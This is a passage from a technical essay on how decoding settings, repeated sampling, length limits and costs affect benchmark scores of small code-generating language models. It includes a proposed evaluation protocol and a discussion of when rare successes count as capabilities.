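The main weakness of this experiment is that Chiarotto and colleagues scored the output by how closely its text resembled the original code and ran no unit tests. Text similarity is an unreliable sign that a program works, as was found when BLEU was used to score Codex's output. The result is therefore weak evidence that seven 7B attempts produce working code more often than one 32B attempt.

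*Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) used tests to score programs written for Java problems. Models of 1.3 to 4 billion parameters each wrote ten programs per problem, and other small models, trained to judge whether code is correct, chose one without running it. In four of five model families, this beat a single answer from a larger model in the same family. The generator and judge fit on a graphics card costing about $1,000, while a model of about 30 billion parameters needs one costing about $17,000.

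Without tests, this is a better result than Hassid and colleagues got from log-probabilities, probably because the judges had special training. But the judges learned from programs for other problems in the same three benchmarks, so they may do worse on unfamiliar code. The price comparison covers only buying the hardware, not the time or energy used per problem.

### Paying by the token

People who use a model over the internet pay per token, and the price may not rise with the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues compared costs on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices. Five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This result is about cheap models rather than small ones, because the DeepSeek model has far more than 10 billion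 parameters.

Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) found the opposite in *Sketch-and-Verify*, a newer comparison of three of Google's Gemini models on HumanEval+. The models' sizes are not public. The cheapest, Flash Lite, wrote 100 programs per problem, and a voting method ran them on generated inputs and chose one from the largest group that behaved alike. This solved 92.7% of the problems. One greedy answer per problem from Flash, the next model up, solved 96.3% at about a twentieth of the price.

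The gap was wider on 19 problems that Flash Lite's greedy answer had failed. Flash Lite solved 53% of them in 100 attempts, while Flash solved 89% with a single answer. This subset is biased against Flash Lite because Jiang, Yi and Zhu chose it from that model's failures. Flash Lite did better when they asked it to list different algorithms first and then write several programs for each. With 100 programs in total, it solved 79% of the 19 problems, still fewer than Flash and at a higher price.

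Cheap tokens also save less if a model uses more of them. *FormulaCode* (2026) tested coding agents on making large code bases run faster. Weaker models often used more tokens per task, and the more expensive models ranked best even on scores adjusted for cost.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before the program starts, which changes the cost of an attempt. While generating text, a model keeps stored data about every earlier token, called the KV cache, and reads it again for each new token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this reading in their cost formula. Leaving out the prompt, it is

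cost per attempt ≈ 2NL + (r + I)DL²,

where D is the size of the cache per token, r depends on the model's design, and I reflects how slow the hardware's memory is compared with its arithmetic. The second term grows with the square of the length. Relative to the first term, it is 75 times as large for a 15,000-token attempt as for a 200-token one.

Small models lose much of their cost advantage once the cache is counted, because cache size shrinks much less than parameter count. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, with over 50 times as many parameters, needs only 8 GB of cache. In Sadhukhan and colleagues' comparison, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model cost the same as 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter model if only parameters are counted, but the same as only about 9,000 if the cache is included.

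The new cost measure reversed the ranking for Qwen3 models. Under the older measure, making many attempts with small models was the most efficient way to score highly on competition mathematics. Under the new one, it was better to move up to the 14-billion-parameter model before adding more attempts. That model also scored best at almost every budget on 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The threshold depends on the model's design as well as its size. For DeepSeek's distilled models, tested on mathematics, it was 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion model in that family has an unusually small cache.

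A fair comparison needs to use the actual length of each attempt, because models follow length instructions poorly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 thinking tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. A strict limit can lower accuracy if it cuts off the reasoning before the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model limited to 512 tokens solved 56.9% of school-level mathematics problems with thinking on and 93.1% with it off.

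The *Kinetics* results assume a cloud server with large batches. Sadhukhan and colleagues caution that on a local machine with little memory, reading the parameters can take most of the running time, which favours smaller models. But long reasoning limits how many attempts such a machine can run at once. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench with thinking on and a 16,000-token limit. Only 5 of 20 attempts finished within the limit, though all five passed. One standard program for running the model ran out of memory with six attempts in parallel.

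## Decoding settings in published evaluations

Papers that test code models often describe the sampling temperature as "default", "standard" or "common". Such a value may come from the evaluation software, the model's developer, the library that runs the model, or an earlier paper, and the values from these sources can differ widely.

### Where default settings come from

Hasan and colleagues ran their 20 small models in the BigCode Evaluation Harness, software that sends a model the problems, collects its programs and runs the tests. They drew ten attempts per problem, which they call the standard configuration in official guidelines, and set the temperature to 0.2 so that the outputs would be nearly deterministic but not identical. OpenCompass' *Code Evaluation Tutorial*, the guide to another harness, also uses ten attempts in its pass@k example, but at a temperature of 0.8. Two teams could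 therefore measure pass@10 with settings that both look standard but have temperatures that differ by a factor of four.

The library that runs the model uses default values for any settings the user leaves unset. The tutorial's pass@k example tells users to turn on random sampling themselves, and someone who forgets may get ten copies of one program. Commercial services can also fix the settings. OpenAI neither discloses the temperature of its GPT-5 reasoning models nor lets users change it, according to *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 models writing Verilog, a chip-design language.

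Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that Qwen3's makers recommend a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. Collini's team kept each model's default top-p, which was 0.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.95 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 1 (no cutoff) for VeriReason, a model with extra training in Verilog.

Researchers take other settings from earlier work. Collini and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.6 because it is "common for code generation tasks", and cited two earlier papers. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) used a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.95, citing earlier studies, for one attempt per problem with six large models. Following precedent makes scores easier to compare, but a setting that suited the models in an earlier paper may not suit the new ones.

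### A low temperature makes top-p stricter

Zhang and Kothari wanted a top-p of 0.95 to leave the models a broad choice of tokens. At a temperature of 0.1, it leaves very little choice, because the usual software applies the temperature before top-p. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 65% and 35% at T = 1. Even at T = 0.2, the more likely token's probability rises to 95.7%, so a top-p of 0.95 discards the other token.

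With two candidates and a top-p of 0.95, the second survives only if its probability at T = 1 is above 1 / (1 + 19^T):

| Temperature | Second token needs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 5% |

Hasan's team used T = 0.2 with a top-p of 0.95, so when choosing between two tokens, their models could never pick one whose probability at T = 1 was below about 36%, however many attempts they made. The exact threshold changes when there are more than two candidates, but a lower temperature still makes the cutoff stricter.

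### What the published settings can support

One recent study avoids sampling altogether. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, used greedy decoding to test whether comments help a model write the code that follows them. The table compares their settings with those of the other studies:

| Study | Small models | Temperature | Top-p | Attempts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
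| Hasan and colleagues | 20 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 10 | pass@1 to pass@10 |
| Ivanova and colleagues | 3 | 0.2, also 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.95 | 10 | pass@1, 5 and 10 |
| Collini and colleagues | 7 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 1 | 20 | pass@1, 5 and 10 |
| Pan and colleagues | 4 | 0 | no effect | 1 | pass@1 |
| Zhang and Kothari | none | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | pass@1 |

The Hasan study is good evidence for large differences in single-attempt performance. All 20 models ran with the same settings, and their average pass@1 over three Python benchmarks ranged from 1% to 67%. The study can't rank models with close scores, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Yi-Coder-9B, which both averaged 59%.

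Its pass@10 scores are harder to interpret. CodeGemma-7B ranked eighth by pass@1 but third by pass@10. On HumanEval, it rose from 42% at pass@1 to 74% at pass@10, while OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B rose only from 73% to 80%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that CodeGemma benefits from the variety of its attempts. But OpenCodeInterpreter's probabilities may be more concentrated, in which case it would have gained more at a temperature of 0.8.

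The paper also prints the shortcut formula for pass@k, which tends to underestimate it. For a problem with one pass in ten attempts, this formula gives a pass@10 of 65%, while the subset estimator gives 100%. The harness calculated the scores, so it may have used a different formula from the printed one.

Collini's team drew 20 attempts and used the subset estimator, which makes their pass@10 less noisy than one based on ten attempts. They tried ten prompting methods on each model without changing its decoding settings, so differences between prompts for the same model are easy to interpret, but differences between models are harder. VeriReason was trained from models such as Qwen2.5-Coder, and on one of the two benchmarks it was only marginally better than Qwen2.5-Coder at similar sizes. But VeriReason ran with a top-p of 1 and Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.8. When a model is choosing between two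 tokens at T = 0.6, a top-p of 0.8 removes the less likely one if its probability before temperature scaling is below about 30%. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and top-p.

Pan and colleagues needed only one attempt because they were looking for large differences on the same problems. They gave four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters the opening comments of a stronger model's solution. When that solution was correct, the small models' pass@1 rose by an average of 17.2 points, far more than the roughly 2 points by which a change of hardware can shift greedy scores.

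Greedy decoding can still distort the size of such an effect. If a comment raises the probability of a crucial token from 45% to 55%, the greedy program may go from wrong to right, although the success rate of sampled attempts would rise by only about 10 points. If the comment raises it from 5% to 45%, the greedy program may not change. The experiment also can't show how much comments would help a model given ten attempts, since it might find some of the same solutions without them.

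### Three temperatures on the same problems

Ivanova and colleagues offer the most direct check on whether temperature changes a study's conclusions. Their main results use a temperature of 0.2, and they repeated the evaluation at 0.6 and 1.0. These are the scores of their three small models in percent, averaged over 12 programming languages, on LiveCodeBench problems from February 2025 onwards:

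| Model | Score | T = 0.2 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | pass@1 | 33.9 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| | pass@5 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| | pass@10 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 58.6 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | pass@1 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| | pass@5 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| | pass@10 | 29.3 | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| OlympicCoder-7B | pass@5 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 40.3 |
| | pass@10 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 46.1 |

(In the paper's pass@10 results for 0.6 and 1.0, these averages appear in the column headed "Python".)

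Seed-Coder-8B follows the usual pattern, in which the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. Qwen3-8B did better at higher temperatures even with one attempt, and its pass@1 rose in all 12 languages when the temperature increased from 0.2 to the recommended 0.6. OlympicCoder-7B's scores barely changed. With ten attempts on about 130 problems in each language, random variation could shift a pass@10 difference by at most about 3.5 points, so the other two models' pass@10 gains of 6.5 and 4.5 points are probably real.

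The three models rank in the same order at every temperature, but the gaps between them change a lot. Qwen3-8B's pass@10 lead over OlympicCoder-7B grows from 5 percentage points at T = 0.2 to 12.5 at T = 1.0. Some rankings against larger models reverse. Seed-Coder-8B beats DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on pass@1 at T = 0.2, 23.0% to 22.0%, but loses at T = 1.0, 20.7% to 25.6%. A reader who saw only the T = 0.2 result might conclude that the 8-billion-parameter model was as good as one four times its size.

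Qwen3-8B's Python score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over ten runs at T = 0.2, compared with 2.5 at T = 0.6. Independent attempts at this many problems can't produce an expected standard deviation much above 4.4, so something besides random sampling may have differed between the runs at 0.2. That difference could explain part of the apparent gain from a higher temperature.

### Comparisons that mislead

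Using one low temperature for every k can make extra attempts look less useful than they are. In the Hasan study, CodeLlama-7B solved 42% of HumanEval with ten attempts at T = 0.2. Hassid and colleagues got 48.9% from the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama with four attempts at T = 0.8. On MBPP, the scores were 53% with ten attempts at the lower temperature and 57.3% with four at the higher one. The two studies may also differ in their prompts and other details, so temperature may not account for the whole gap.

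Greedy scores and sampled scores also don't belong in the same ranking, because sampling at T = 1 can lower a small model's score by more than 12 points. Hasan and colleagues list published results for larger models that used temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 and from one to 100 attempts, and say that comparing those scores directly with their own would not be reliable. They then suggest that well-trained small models can match large ones under specific benchmark conditions, a conclusion that depends on such a comparison.

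A short length limit can affect scores more than temperature does, especially for models that reason before they answer. In Pan's greedy test with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 37.0% of LiveCodeBench v6. Ivanova and colleagues measured 65.6% for the same model in Python on all 1,055 problems at T = 0.2, using thinking mode and length limits chosen for each model. The 29-point difference is far too large to be explained by the small change in temperature, and most of it probably comes from how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. The 512-token limit that Hasan's team used for most tasks is less of a problem for short Python functions from models that don't reason first, but it would give a current reasoning model a very low score.

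Comparisons can also be unfair when one model runs at its best setting and the others share a common one. Ivanova's team compared 17 of their Python scores with those published by model makers or on leaderboards, and 16 of theirs were lower. They attribute the differences to natural variation, but variation alone would rarely shift 16 of 17 scores in the same direction. Their lower temperature is one possible reason. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B has a published score of 61.4% on the newest problems. Ivanova's team measured 56.0% at T = 0.2 and 62.8% at T = 0.6, which closes the gap. But for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, the higher temperature raised the score only from 43.8% to 44.9%, still well below the published 51.8%.

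### A protocol for a small model

Suppose a team wants pass@1 and pass@10 for a code model with 3 billion parameters. It has 300 problems with strict tests, all newer than the model's training data. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Set aside 100 problems at random for tuning and keep the other 200 for the final scores. Check that the tuning set includes plenty of problems that the model solves about once in ten attempts.
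2. Fix the prompt and a top-p of 0.95. Raise the length limit until fewer than 1% of attempts reach it, and count any that still do as failures unless they pass the tests.
3. Draw 50 attempts per tuning problem at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which makes 30,000 programs. Test the maker's recommended setting as well if it uses a different top-p or top-k.
4. Choose the best temperature for pass@1 and, separately, the best for pass@10. If several neighbouring temperatures score within 2 or 3 points of each other, take the middle one. If the best is at the end of the range, extend the range.
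5. Draw 50 new attempts per problem on the other 200 problems at each chosen temperature, which makes another 20,000 programs. Run greedy decoding once and report it on its own line.
6. Calculate pass@k for each problem with the subset estimator and average the results. For the 95% interval, resample whole problems several thousand times.
7. Give every other model in the comparison the same sweep. To compare two models, resample the same problems for both and calculate the interval for the difference.

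Generating 50,000 programs is practical with a small model. At 200 tokens per program, a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^16 operations, which take 100 minutes on hardware that sustains 10 trillion operations per second. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about a third as much computation. Long prompts or reasoning would add to these figures.

With 50 attempts per problem, randomness in the attempts gives pass@10 on the 200 test problems a margin of error of at most 2.8 points. The choice of problems can widen the total margin to about 7 points, so a team with spare computing time should add problems before attempts. A team with far fewer than 300 problems can tune by leave-one-out instead of setting aside a third of them.

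The report should then state:

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, size, number format, and whether thinking was on |
| Problems | Benchmark release, dates, number of problems, and which tests |
| Prompt | Full text, including any worked examples |
| Decoding | Temperature for each k, top-p, top-k and length limit |
| Length | Share of attempts that reached the limit |
| Source of settings | Harness, maker, library, earlier paper or own tuning, with every value tried |
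| Attempts | Number per problem, how the seeds were set, and the pass@k formula |
| Scores | Pass@1 and pass@10 with 95% intervals, and greedy separately |
| Software | Harness and library versions, and the hardware |

The team should also publish the number of passes for each problem at each temperature. If each count comes from 50 attempts, other researchers can calculate pass@k for any k up to 50 and compare their own models on the same problems.

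## Whether usual settings understate small models

Someone who thinks that published scores are unfair to small code models could argue as follows:

1. A usual score is the success rate of one attempt per problem under one decoding setting.
2. On many problems, a small model writes a right program with a real but modest probability, and such a score hides this.
3. A success that a user can draw out reliably, at a feasible cost, counts as a capability.
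4. The usual score therefore understates what small models are capable of.

Many teams report pass@1, and some report nothing else. Whether this understates small models depends on how often they solve problems only after many attempts, and on whether such a success should count as a capability.

### What a single-attempt score can't register

Under greedy decoding, a problem counts as failed if the one program the model generates is wrong, even if the model often solves that problem when sampled. Averaging over many sampled attempts counts those successes, but the benchmark's overall average doesn't show which problems they came from.

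Single-attempt scores also respond weakly to progress on hard problems. By Orly and colleagues' formula, a problem has less influence on the score the further its hardness is from the number of attempts. Among problems with at least 37% of the maximum influence, the hardest is about 20 times as hard as the easiest. With one attempt, these problems have success probabilities between about 15% and 96%, and with 100 attempts, between about 0.16% and 3.1%. The ranges don't overlap, so pass@1 and pass@100 largely measure a model on different problems.

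This matters most when comparing small models with each other. If one model has p = 0.5% on every problem in HumanEval and a better one has p = 1%, their pass@1 scores differ by half a percentage point, which is less than one problem out of 164, but their pass@100 scores are 39% and 63%.

Hu and colleagues (2023) built a method called PassUntil, which keeps drawing attempts at a problem until one passes. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that a single attempt passes. With massive sampling, they could measure tiny pass rates in small models, and they found that pass rates grew smoothly with model size where coarser scores showed no growth. So a score near zero can hide real differences between small models. PassUntil is therefore useful for predicting how a larger model will perform, but a model that passes once in 10,000 attempts is still of little use to a programmer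 who wants working code.

### Do small models have successes that greedy decoding hides?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case that the usual settings understate small models. They argue that an ability is a property of a model and its decoding method together, and that greedy decoding can hide it. To test this, they gave open models a few worked examples and asked them to label reviews and Reddit comments by sentiment or sarcasm. They compared the greedy label with the most common label among 16 samples at a temperature of 0.7. Most models scored 8 to 22 points lower with greedy decoding.

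These numbers may be unreliable, because the caption of the figure that plots accuracy against the number of samples still contains the word "Placeholder". The size of the gap is also surprising. If each label were a single token, greedy decoding would choose the most probable label, and a vote over many samples would usually choose the same one. The two can disagree systematically only if several texts lead to the same label. For example, a model might write "sarcastic" 30% of the time, "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Greedy decoding then answers "no", while a vote would usually choose the sarcastic label, which has 60% of the probability.

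This effect should be stronger for code, because a programming problem has many more correct solutions than a comment's label has wordings. But correct answers that a model rarely produces lose votes, and many of the successes at issue for small code models are rare.

The better evidence comes from benchmarks that run the generated code. The LiveCodeBench results of Orly and colleagues include problems that need only slight sampling randomness to solve, and CodeGen-2B's score on HumanEval+ rose from 15.1% to 55.8% with 100 attempts. But more attempts don't help every small model on every benchmark. Gemma-2B eventually solved some CodeContests problems, while the Pythia models solved none in 10,000 attempts each.

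### Results that point the other way

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, found that greedy decoding beat sampling for five models on 500 competition mathematics questions. Their method, LatentSeek, adjusts the model's internal representation of the start of an answer over a few rounds, guided by the model's own grading, so these are not results for ordinary decoding. The scores are in percent, with a temperature of 0.7 for sampling:

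| Model | Greedy, boxed answer | Sampled, boxed answer | Greedy, JSON answer | Sampled, JSON answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 74.0 | 57.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.4 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 49.6 | 47.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 68.4 |

Sampling scored lower in all ten comparisons. The largest drop was 12 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Some of that drop may come from formatting errors rather than mathematical ones. With the other prompt, the largest model's score dropped slightly more than the smallest model's.

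This doesn't really contradict the claim about hidden successes, because sampled attempts can be worse on average and still occasionally solve a question that greedy decoding never solves. Checking whether this happens would require results for each question over many attempts, and the comparison contains only totals.

Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that hidden successes are hard to draw out without tests. They ran the models without LatentSeek on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With JSON answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 15.3% with a single step-by-step answer, 8.8% with a majority vote, and 7.7% with a best-of-ten selection. For the 14-billion-parameter model, voting raised the score from 91.8% to 92.5%. With the boxed format, voting raised the small model's score by one point. More samples helped little or did harm when there was no reliable way to recognise a right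 answer among them.

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) looked for a better answer than the greedy one and found none. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a puzzle about two trains and recorded the probability of its answer. Then they wrote their own correct solution, asked the model to rewrite or verify it, and recorded the probability of that text. The model's own answer was about 400 million times as probable.

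This is very weak evidence. The model's answer was already correct, so there was no hidden success to find. We also can't infer much about p, the total probability of all correct solutions, from the low probability of one particular solution. Ma and Liu call the experiment a limited probe and report log-probabilities for only one model and one puzzle.

Repeated sampling with tests shows that the claim about hidden successes holds for many small models on many coding problems, but it holds for larger models too. For a single problem, the gap between pass@10 and pass@1 is largest, at 70 points, when each attempt has about a 23% chance of success. The models with the most to gain are therefore those with many problems near that rate, whatever their size. On HumanEval, the 12-billion-parameter Codex gained far more points from 100 attempts than the 12-million-parameter one.

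### Are small models more sensitive to temperature?

If they are, then running every model at the same temperature could be unfair to small ones even with a single attempt each. The difficulty is that sensitivity depends on how one measures it. Song and colleagues' HumanEval scores for three Qwen2 models, with greedy decoding and with sampling at T = 1, give these losses:

| Model | Points lost at T = 1 | Share of the score lost | Factor by which the odds of passing fell |
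|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 17.2 | 61% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.3 | 45% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.5 | 29% | 2.3 |

The odds, p/(1 − p), are probably the fairest measure of the three, because they don't automatically favour high or low scores. They set the smallest model apart but hardly distinguish the other two.

In a newer comparison, *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models at five temperatures on writing scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program. Flash Lite, the lightest, peaked sharply at T = 0.7 and got worse above 1.0. Pro, the largest, performed almost equally well from 0 to 1.5. For example, at T = 0, 69.2% of its scripts for text descriptions ran, compared with 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1.0.

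The apparent effect of size disappears at T = 2.0 on one of the two kinds of task. When the prompt included reference images, Flash Lite's success rate was about 17 points lower than at T = 0.7, and Pro's was about 18 points lower. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and the success rate includes any script that runs and produces an object, even the wrong one.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that greedy decoding made Flash Lite use far more thinking tokens. On the text descriptions, it used about 63,000 per task at T = 0, compared with 4,000 at T = 0.7, and one pass through the 212 tasks cost $20.34 instead of $2.47. Pro showed no such increase. An evaluator who combined greedy decoding with a limit of, say, 16,000 tokens would probably cut off many of Flash Lite's attempts and record them as failures. For light reasoning models, such cutoffs could understate performance more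 than the choice between two moderate temperatures.

Model family can matter as much as size. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) had six models write simulations of mechanical systems and checked them against expert versions, using 1,000 tasks at each of 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. Two Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, barely changed. The other models, including some about as large as the Gemma models, also declined when they didn't reason first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures once it was allowed to reason more. All six models exceed the 10-billion-parameter limit for a small model.

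Few of these comparisons isolate size. Song and colleagues compare different sizes of Qwen2, and Biagiola and colleagues compare different sizes of Gemma 2. Both run tests on the code. In both families, the smallest model loses the most at T = 1, at least in proportion to its score. In Gemma 2, the 9-billion-parameter model is as stable as the 27-billion one, so any disadvantage may be confined to the very smallest models. Results from two 2024 families aren't enough to establish a rule for current models.

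Some of the apparent sensitivity to temperature also comes from the rule used to remove unlikely tokens. Roush (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. At T = 2, coding agents built on three Qwen3.5 models fixed none of 100 GitHub issues with top-p or top-k sampling. The same agents fixed 46 to 62 with top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same amount, so changing it doesn't change which tokens are allowed.

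Roush found that most sampling rules performed about equally well at T = 1. A collapse at a very high temperature is therefore better evidence about the sampling software than about the model's ability, while a loss between 0.2 and 1.0 is harder to attribute to the software.

### When does a rare success count as a capability?

In an appendix to the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is "possibly latent". A model meets this definition if someone can get it to perform the task by changing the prompt, by training it on a small amount of data, or by another technique that uses what is already in the model instead of adding something new. It also meets the definition if it can do a second task that requires the first.

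"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" counts a model as capable of a task if a different prompt can get it to do the task. The paper applies this definition to bugs in the code Codex writes. Codex wrote better code when the prompt began with three correct solutions to other problems than when it had no examples. By the paper's definition, Codex was capable of better code than the standard prompt produced.

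The definition leaves unclear whether drawing many attempts and running tests also counts as using what is already in the model, because it sets no limit on how much the tests can help. Without a limit, even a sampler that picks tokens uniformly at random would count as a capable programmer. A sampler with no cut-off gives every possible program some probability, so a random one with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens would eventually write any given 100-token program, though the probability is about 1 in 10^542 per attempt.

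The words "reliably" and "feasible cost" in the argument are there to exclude such cases. To have a 95% chance of at least one pass, a user needs about 3/p attempts. The table shows the time this takes for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 200-token programs on hardware sustaining 10 trillion operations per second, leaving out the time to run the tests:

| Success probability p | Attempts for a 95% chance | Computing time |
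|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 8 seconds |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 27 years |

This table shows no sharp boundary between what the model can and can't solve, and a reasonable cutoff would move as hardware gets cheaper. That is slightly odd, since the model itself doesn't change. It seems better to include the number of attempts in the claim, for example that this model can solve this problem in about 600 attempts, given good tests.

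The amount of sampling needed to solve a problem isn't enough to judge a model's ability, because some problems are easy to solve by luck. One way to separate luck from ability is to estimate how much of the solution could have come from the tests. Using tests to choose one program from N attempts supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, or about 15 bits for 30,000 attempts. Specifying one particular 100-token program takes about 1,800 bits. A typical problem can be solved by many programs, so it requires fewer bits than that, but usually still far more than 15, and the model must have supplied the rest. Passing seven tests with yes-or-no answers takes only 7 bits, so a pass after 600 attempts at such a problem is almost no evidence of ability.

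So the premise about capability is reasonable for code with demanding tests and a p of perhaps one in 10,000 or higher. It also assumes that the tests exist. Without them, a user has 600 programs and no way to find the right one.

### One try, a system with tests, and ruling an ability out

Whether the usual score understates a small model depends on who is asking.

A programmer who will use only the first answer should look at pass@1, measured at the setting they will use, because correct answers in later samples won't help them. A score can still be too low if the evaluator chose a poor setting, but the error is often modest. In Ivanova and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 was about 4 points higher at T = 1.0 than at 0.2. The error can be much larger when a length limit cuts off the model's reasoning.

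Someone who builds a system that generates several programs, runs good tests and keeps one that passes can expect accuracy far above the model's pass@1, so the usual settings do understate small models for this use. The relevant score is accuracy after selection, with a number of attempts within the builder's budget. With good tests, pass@k is closer to this score than pass@1 is, although accuracy falls somewhat below pass@k when incorrect programs pass the tests.

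An evaluator who has to rule an ability out, for example the ability to write a harmful program, faces a harder problem. The usual score is nearly useless for this, and even many failures prove less than they seem to. If all of n attempts fail and the true success probability is at its 95% upper limit, someone else who makes K attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.05^(K/n).

Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts and none works. Someone who makes 17 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, but the chance could be as high as 26% with 100 attempts and 95% with 1,000. To keep the limit at 5%, the evaluator needs to make about 58 times as many attempts as the other person will. These are worst cases. Results on easier versions of the task can justify a lower estimate, but only with added assumptions about how the success probability falls as difficulty rises.

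Those limits also hold only for the prompt and decoding setting that the evaluator used. The other person can try other temperatures, improve the prompt or train the model further, all of which are allowed under the Codex definition. An evaluator who wants to rule something out should therefore tune the settings in the model's favour and then assume someone else will do a little better. It also matters whether that person can recognise a success, which they often can with code by running the program and checking whether it did what they wanted.

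### When usual settings overstate a small model

A greedy or low-temperature score overstates the performance a user will get if their software samples at T = 1. Going by Song and colleagues' tests, someone who chose Llama-3-8B for its greedy HumanEval score but left the temperature at 1 would get little more than half that score.

Pass@k overstates how well a model works for a user who has no tests to pick out a correct sample. Scores can be inflated further by incorrect programs that pass the tests, benchmark problems in the training data, and tuning the temperature on the test problems.

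Benchmark prompts are also cleaner than much real code. Besides the correct examples described above, Chen and colleagues tried starting the prompt with three solutions that contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after these, and an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. A HumanEval score therefore probably overstates how well a model will do in a file that already has mistakes. The performance gap between prompts with buggy examples and prompts with correct ones grew with model size, so clean prompts may inflate large models' scores more than small models'.

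In tests of instruction following, Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording often failed when the prompt was paraphrased or its parts were reordered. A single greedy run on one wording can't reveal this, so its score can include problems the model would fail if the user phrased the request differently, as well as leave out problems it would solve on most sampled attempts.
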